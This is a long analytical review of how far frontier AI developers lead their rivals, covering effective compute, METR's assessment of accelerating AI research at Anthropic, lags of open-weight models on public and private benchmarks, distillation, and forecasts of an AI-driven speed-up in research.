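GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. If a point on AECI represents the same gain in effective compute as a point on Epoch's index, the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 correspond to about 11 times the effective compute. That is close to the tenfold gain from reasoning that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

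Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in models whose developers publish the weights. Among reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web text and other data. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for closed models. If it does, a follower that never learned the leader's pretraining methods could still advance about half as fast by improving everything else.

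Anthropic's loss curve also falls over time, but it doesn't show which company is ahead. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains in its summary of Kaplan's reply.

According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. That threshold is less than a quarter of the estimated training compute for xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025. "Most" may exclude Anthropic's largest models, so its best one could have used more. But a leading company was still selling competitive models trained with far less compute than a rival had used for an older one. The ability to compete with less compute has to come from better methods, better data or help from larger models, as the statistical comparisons also suggested.

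### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff examined how quickly Anthropic was making progress of this kind, using internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and unreleased models, along with about fifteen interviews. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

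The main evidence is AECI, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from alternative analyses, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

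The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without them, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. Measuring Anthropic's lead from released models alone may therefore underestimate it.

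The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed as much as before by growing at its old rate. METR's statement also doesn't cover the chips Anthropic used for experiments or for running AI agents, which is where extra compute should help if greater scale leads to better algorithms.

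To estimate roughly how much the other inputs would have to contribute, suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved 2.8-fold. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and compute still grows fivefold, algorithms, data and post-training together have to improve about 30-fold a year. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, they have to improve about 8-fold. A developer that kept a year's 30-fold improvement to itself would gain a factor of almost 11 over a rival still improving at the old rate, which is the low end of the lead that Aschenbrenner predicted. But OpenAI's loss curve shows that Anthropic's main rival is improving too.

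METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the estimates are accurate, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity came with only a doubling in the pace of progress. Some of the benefit may not have reached finished models yet, and some may have been lost while researchers waited for experiments.

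The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public version of the index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got large-scale reinforcement learning to work about a year after OpenAI. This would also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration happened mainly because a powerful method reached a second developer, which then caught up and took the lead. METR, which saw much more of the evidence, still attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but the published data aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

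### What the redactions say about secrets

Anthropic said that it redacted much of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

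The concern seems sincere, because the secrecy worked against the company's own aim. It had invited METR to give the public an independent view and then made that view hard to check. But a company can be wrong about what its rivals already know, and it has reason to withhold anything that might help even one of them. The redactions also don't show what kind of knowledge was withheld. A new training algorithm would be an algorithmic secret in the strict sense, while a benchmark score, a hiring plan or a breakdown of compute would help rivals decide where to invest without giving them a method.

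Some of the information laboratories withhold may not be very valuable. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's losses because they show competitors more clearly where the company stands, then decided that shared safety measures mattered more. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic. If it did, Anthropic first withheld those figures, then published them within a month.

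METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR had evidence that returns to research weren't falling or only lacked evidence that they were. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

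Public statements are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

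## How far behind followers are, and how they catch up

Outsiders can measure how long rivals take to match the models that Anthropic and OpenAI release, even though they can't check what Anthropic redacted. The best-measured followers are developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders, especially DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM). Estimates of their lag range from about two to ten months, depending largely on the tests used.

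### How researchers count the months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many resamples of the benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

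Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and the best open model on any given day. According to its *Trends in AI*, the leaders' best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The stricter six-month figure is therefore probably closer to the truth. Epoch estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

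Raschka (2026) gives a more recent count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an Artificial Analysis index that keeps scores comparable over time. For an open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 |
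| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted parity on that date. When the day came, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days in a month because a lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. A count on a single date depends a lot on who released a model last. Raschka also counts from the day the weights came out, but Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro online since October, so Moonshot itself was less far behind than its weights were.

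In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject measuring all models on a single scale. They argue that people design every benchmark to separate the models of the day, developers raise their scores on it, and then everyone stops caring about it. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on its own benchmarks. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

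Three eras allow only two comparisons, though, and the catch-up times measure how long followers took to match a fixed model, not how far they are behind the current leader. A follower can match the first closed reasoning model sooner than anyone matched the first chatbot and still be as far behind the current leader as before. The newest era is also the hardest to measure. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that benchmarking shifts to new subjects every 12 to 18 months and that measurement improves the longer one approach to training lasts.

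### Longer lags on unfamiliar tests

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the team behind the WeirdML coding test, separates nine public benchmarks from eight private ones. For each benchmark, the post measures the lag as the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does, usually in steps of five percentage points. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since.

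Government testers have found long lags too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits both so that the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had any results and gave five subjects equal weight. It concluded that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was level with models only two months old.

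| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
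| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Tuning to familiar tests probably explains part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. Scores on the mathematics and science tests are also near the maximum, which hides differences in ability. Private testers often run Chinese models through third-party services to protect their questions, and a faulty service can lower the scores. This is unlikely to explain the pattern, because CAISI ran V4 itself and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA.

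Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level on hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, which no developer had seen, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it lagged by four months on 70 short tasks and by just under seven on long simulated attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated-attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the next version, GLM-5.3,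 six to seven months behind on hacking and about seven months behind on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

### What a lag in months leaves out

The same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how fast the leader is improving. If the leader gains 7 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 3.5 points. If the leader speeds up to 14 points a year, the same six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score did grow almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. When Kimi K3 came out, Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that it was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now."

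The length of software engineering tasks that a model can complete now doubles about every four months, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At that rate, a follower eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it could have handled tasks almost half as long.

A lag also leaves out the leader's latest jump until a follower matches it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, but the lag didn't include that nine-point gap because nobody could yet say how long an open model would need to close it. AISI gives the same warning about its hacking estimate. Followers took four to seven months to match the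 models of late 2025 and early 2026, but that doesn't predict whether they will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Nearly all of these counts start from a public release, and leaders don't release everything. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #162* that a leak in early 2026 revealed that Anthropic had a model larger than Opus, called Mythos, and was giving access only to people working on cybersecurity. The actual lag between two developers is the public lag plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. If Anthropic keeps a model private for four months and Moonshot keeps one private for a month, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of six.

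The effect of a missing model depends on the task. CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench, barely above the 78% of GPT-5.5, a model anyone could buy. On ExploitBench, where a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

A few errors can make followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Some closed developers have had access to parts of supposedly private tests, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, which may make the closed models look further ahead than they were. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, so counting only open-weight models can overstate how far behind Chinese developers are. These errors are probably smaller than the ones that make followers look closer, but they are a reason not to treat ten months as a minimum.

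### Three ways to make up for a tenth of the compute

Six or eight months is a short lag for companies with so few chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anson Ho describes three ways a developer might overcome such a handicap: inventing better algorithms faster than the leaders do, copying the leaders' algorithms, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

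Ho thinks invention is the only one of the three that could put a follower ahead, and he doubts that it favours followers. DeepSeek has produced notable methods, such as a form of attention that needs less memory and a reinforcement learning formula that needs less compute. A shortage of chips also encourages a company to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute, while a leader with a huge training run at stake may prefer proven methods. But leaders can run far more experiments. They also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google both had ample compute when they developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

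Copying can be very fast, even when the leader publishes little. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. A small academic team knew the broad outline of the design but not the exact architecture, the loss functions or the training methods. Within seven months the team had built its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published a paper on it the same day DeepMind's full paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and by Ho's estimate it used about half as much training compute.

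OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months, and Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's own very speculative estimate for o1. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. This may be partly because an announcement shows that an idea works, which gives rivals a reason to work hard on it.

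Even so, Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't remove their need for research. Leaders copy too, and open models are the easiest to copy from, but copying helps leaders less because whoever is behind has more to learn.

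Of the ways followers catch up, distillation has the best quantitative evidence. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples from R1. The table gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
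| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Comparing active parameters understates the difference in size, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about twenty times as many as the largest distilled model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored less than five points below R1 on MATH. On GPQA, which needs more knowledge, it scored 22 points lower, and the smallest model was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ho reads the results as a several-fold saving in pretraining compute on GPQA and a saving of a hundredfold or more on MATH. He is suspicious of both estimates because they differ so much, and he settles on a several-fold saving for broad ability.

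Distillation takes little data. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. If MiniMax collected the 10 million exchanges Anthropic alleges, at around 10,000 tokens each, it had about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in DeepSeek's examples. But distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in use, and much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the training tasks and pay for the reinforcement learning.

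Ho concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several, that copying and invention add little net advantage, and that the follower probably still can't compete at the frontier. He calls this a weak guess.

Epoch's 8-point gap allows a rough check of Ho's guess. If 6.5 points correspond to 2.7 times the effective compute, 8 points correspond to 3.4 times. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore have made up for a factor of about three of the tenfold difference in compute. If followers are nine months behind, as the private benchmarks suggest, the gap is 10.5 points, or fivefold in effective compute, and they have made up for only a factor of two. Both results fit Ho's guess, although spending on compute is a poor stand-in for the compute behind a particular model.

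When single models are compared, a follower can look more efficient partly because its model came out later. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch's index. But Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later. Ho has estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. If so, half a year of progress that everyone shared accounts for about a factor of three of the elevenfold difference.

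### Kimi K3 and its successors

Three months after Ho's essay, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of chatbots and cost 40% less. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, it was close to GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, and Fable 5, released five weeks earlier.

Tests of hacking gave a very different result. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. It was still clearly better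 than GLM-5.2, the previous best open model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American developers block many hacking requests, which leaves rivals with few good answers to train on. Weaker reinforcement learning could also be a reason, since long attacks depend on skills that it builds.

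Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, and more likely six, with its pretraining further behind than its later training. He thinks Moonshot distilled from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, but that distillation doesn't come close to explaining all of the model's improvement. Size explains much of it. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open model so far, and Moonshot can't easily repeat such an increase. An unofficial early estimate of its score on Epoch's index put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

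Moonshot also invented two changes to how information passes through the network for Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot credits them with making scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in Kimi K2, which was a year old by then. That gain is substantial, but slightly below the usual estimate of threefold a year for the whole field. It helps Moonshot keep up, but would not put the company ahead unless better data and training added much more.

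The next release is better evidence that followers can gain ground. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more post-training, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its lag at release was 64 days, down from 95 for Kimi K3. In the roughly 100 days between the two weight releases, Moonshot covered about 131 days of the leaders' public progress, apparently without a new pretraining run. Part of this gain is lucky timing, because leaders release models in jumps. But the gain fits Ivanov's finding that open reasoning models keep improving even at a fixed pretraining loss.

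Like Meta and xAI before it, Amazon trails despite having plenty of chips. It owns far more than Moonshot, yet its model Ergo came out 175 days behind. Amazon may have chosen to train a smaller, cheaper model, since Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, less than half as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Overall, Ho's judgement has held up. No open model had caught the leaders by December 2026, and the lag on public indexes was still about three months. He had expected export controls to keep the gap between China and the United States from narrowing much for two or three years, and the private test results are largely consistent with that. But the followers' models have become more useful. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

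### If leaders withhold their best models

A follower that copies a method can use it on every later model and improve it, as DeepSeek could after working out how to train a reasoning model. A company that distils Claude, by training its own model on Claude's answers, acquires some of Claude's skill without learning how Anthropic produced it, so it has to distil again when the next Claude appears. Distillation can also help the company's own reinforcement learning, by giving it a better starting point.

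| Route | What the follower gets | Effect if the leader withholds its best model |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Its own algorithm | None |
| Copying through papers, staff or reconstruction | The leader's algorithm | Slower, with fewer public clues |
| Distillation | Results of the leader's algorithm | Limited to models that the follower can still use |

Withholding models would therefore quickly hurt distillation, the route that Ho thinks helps followers most, more than any other route. Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Kimi K3 came out, and the US government's attempt to restrict Fable made it unavailable worldwide for three weeks around that time. If Moonshot did distil from Fable, it must have done so in the last weeks of training. If a leader waited six months before selling a model, a follower would have to start distilling six months later or use a weaker model.

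Copying would slow down less. The RoseTTAFold team needed DeepMind's outline, and o1's imitators needed to know that o1 existed, so if labs said nothing, followers would lose both the clues and the proof that an idea works. But researchers would still change jobs and talk. News of Mythos leaked while Anthropic was still holding the model back.

Withholding a model also costs the leader revenue, because few people can use it. Hindustan Times reports that during the three weeks without Fable, many companies reconsidered their dependence on a single laboratory and tried open models instead. A leader might accept that loss if its best model were worth more for research inside the company than as a product. Open models would then appear to catch up, because public measures of the lag would compare them with the models still on sale while the leader moved further ahead in private.

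## How the uncertainty limits forecasts of a laboratory's lead

To forecast a leader's advantage, outsiders have to estimate how much more effective compute the leader has, including any gains it keeps private, and how fast the follower's effective compute is growing. If the follower keeps growing at a steady rate, it reaches the leader's present level after:

time lag = ln(ratio of effective compute) ÷ ln(follower's yearly growth in effective compute)

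The table illustrates this formula for threefold and tenfold gaps and is not a published forecast. The 15-fold row multiplies two common estimates of yearly growth: fivefold in training compute, which Epoch AI still reported in November 2026, and threefold in algorithmic efficiency.

| Follower's yearly growth | Lag for a threefold gap | Lag for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 3 months | 6 months |
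| 15-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| 7.5-fold | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 1.5-fold | 33 months | 68 months |

When growth is fast, its exact rate has little effect on the lag. Raising the rate from 15-fold to 100-fold shortens the longer lag by only four months. But when growth is slow, a small change in the rate can change the lag by years. Forecasts of a laboratory's lead in months are therefore least reliable if returns saturate.

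Some slowing is likely in any case. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, if companies train for longer or use more of their chips for training, but not indefinitely. If training compute also slowed to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, their combined growth would be 7.5-fold a year.

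When growth in effective compute slows, a follower's lag can lengthen even as the capability gap shrinks. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, a difference worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the follower is ten months behind. Some years later, the follower has narrowed the compute gap to threefold, or about 7 points, but growth has slowed to threefold a year. The lag is now 12 months, so measuring only the lag would wrongly suggest that the leader had pulled further ahead.

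The formula can also convert a lag into a ratio of effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the three-month lag on public indexes means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and the eight- to ten-month lag on private benchmarks means that it has six to ten times as much. A forecast therefore starts from a ratio that is uncertain by a factor of three to five, even before it makes any assumption about saturation.

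The weakest assumption is that the follower's growth doesn't depend on the leader. Followers copy and distil, so part of their growth stops if the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level) from the catch-up time (how long the follower would need if the leader halted today). In its simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount each month, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, then

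catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of its initial progress came from diffusion. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan inferred the 81% from a 12-month catch-up time proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring it. In the simplest version, the share ranges from 58% for an eight-month lag to 94% for a four-month lag.

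### Forecasts of how long the lead is

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project forecasts that China will be three to six months behind the United States, even if America has five times as much compute. The formula gives a lead of seven months for the whole fivefold difference at 15-fold growth. The forecasters argue that national totals are misleading because the compute in a single project matters more. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips better than the United States did, it could catch up or take the lead.

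The company figures alone imply a lag of seven to ten months, since OpenAI has five to ten times DeepSeek's share. A shorter lag of three to six months would require Chinese developers to make up much of the difference by pooling chips, copying or distilling.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* goes further, saying a Chinese laboratory could take a visible lead on a major leaderboard. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the United States and China had effectively closed. A developer can top a public leaderboard and still be months behind on private tests, so this forecast and the AI Futures Project's could both come true.

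Aschenbrenner forecast a tenfold advantage, but how long that lead would last depends on how fast a follower grows. A follower would need about two years to close it at threefold yearly growth, but ten months at 15-fold.

### Four combinations of early and late saturation

These growth rates depend on whether spending on compute and research keeps producing gains. Compute saturates early if larger training runs soon add little ability. Research saturates early if useful new methods soon become too expensive to find. The last column of the table names those who come closest to expecting each case, though few of them would accept it in exactly this form.

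| Compute | Research | What happens to the lead | What outsiders would see | Who comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | Lasts in ability, but is short in months | Loss keeps falling, and withheld models are much better than released ones | Aschenbrenner |
| Late | Early | Goes to whoever has the most chips | Rankings match training compute | Mertens and colleagues |
| Early | Late | Goes to whoever has methods that rivals lack, or disappears if the methods spread | Models with modest training runs reach the top | Hooker; Gundlach and colleagues, if methods spread |
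| Early | Early | Small in ability, but long in months | Records become rare, and rivals have similar scores | Ord, in part |

If both keep yielding gains, a leader that outspends its rivals can stay ahead on any measure without a ceiling. A threefold gap lasts only five months, but a lot of progress happens in each of those months. The laboratories' own figures from 2026 fit this case best, since OpenAI's loss fell steeply and METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns at Anthropic.

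If research stops producing better algorithms first, followers eventually learn all the useful ones and only compute separates the developers. Effective compute then grows fivefold a year, so a threefold gap in compute equals a lead of eight months, and a tenfold gap equals 17 months. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models and treats it as the basis of America's lead. The essay's argument doesn't require algorithmic progress to stop, but would be strongest if progress did stop. So far this scenario doesn't fit the rankings well, because Meta and xAI had plenty of chips when they fell behind.

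The formula fails if the returns to compute saturate while research continues to improve models. The compute-equivalent gain measures a method by the compute it saves, and saving compute adds little ability when extra compute adds little. A new method then helps the leader only if it raises the ceiling on ability, as some reinforcement learning methods do, and the follower's lag is the time it takes to learn the method or find a substitute. If new methods only save compute, followers converge on the leader's ability, as in *Meek Models*.

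If both saturate early, hardly anyone's models improve. At 1.5-fold annual growth, the follower needs almost three years to close a threefold gap, but customers may barely notice the difference between the models. Developers would also have less reason to spend. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model competition as a game in which each developer divides its investment among subjects such as mathematics and coding. Each tries to maximise how often its model beats the others, minus what the investment costs. A small improvement raises a model's win rate most when the models are evenly matched. On the logistic curve behind Elo ratings, a developer that already wins 90% of comparisons gains about a third as much from the same improvement as one that wins half.

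Raman and colleagues compared this with data from LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many models. Developers improved most in subjects where they were behind, and the frontier became more crowded. But developers kept their particular strengths, so models with similar overall scores weren't interchangeable. The crowding is only weak evidence that returns have saturated, because people who vote on everyday questions may not notice differences that affect whether a model can finish a week's work.

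### When AI does the research

All four cases treat research as something each developer buys. But if AI systems do most of the research, the leader's best model speeds up the leader's own research first. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

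*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), as summarised by GovAI, estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. A developer with more chips would then, in effect, also have more researchers. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and they warn that a small lead could become decisive for a company or a state. They also accept that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns to research could prevent this. Training runs also take time, however many researchers there are. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*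 models such waits as a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible.

Published lags would be slow to show that a leader was accelerating. Suppose the leader has three times the follower's effective compute and both grow 15-fold a year, which makes the lag 4.9 months. The leader then speeds up to 150-fold a year, roughly what METR's estimate for Anthropic implies, while the follower continues as before. Six months later the leader has 9.5 times the follower's effective compute, but the calendar lag, which is what researchers measure, has risen only to 5.4 months. At its old rate, the follower now needs ten months to reach the leader's present level. If it also sped up to 150-fold a year, it would need only 5.4 months. The length of the lead depends heavily on how soon the speed-up spreads to rivals, which nobody has measured.

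Forecasts of the acceleration are also unstable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They read METR's study as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

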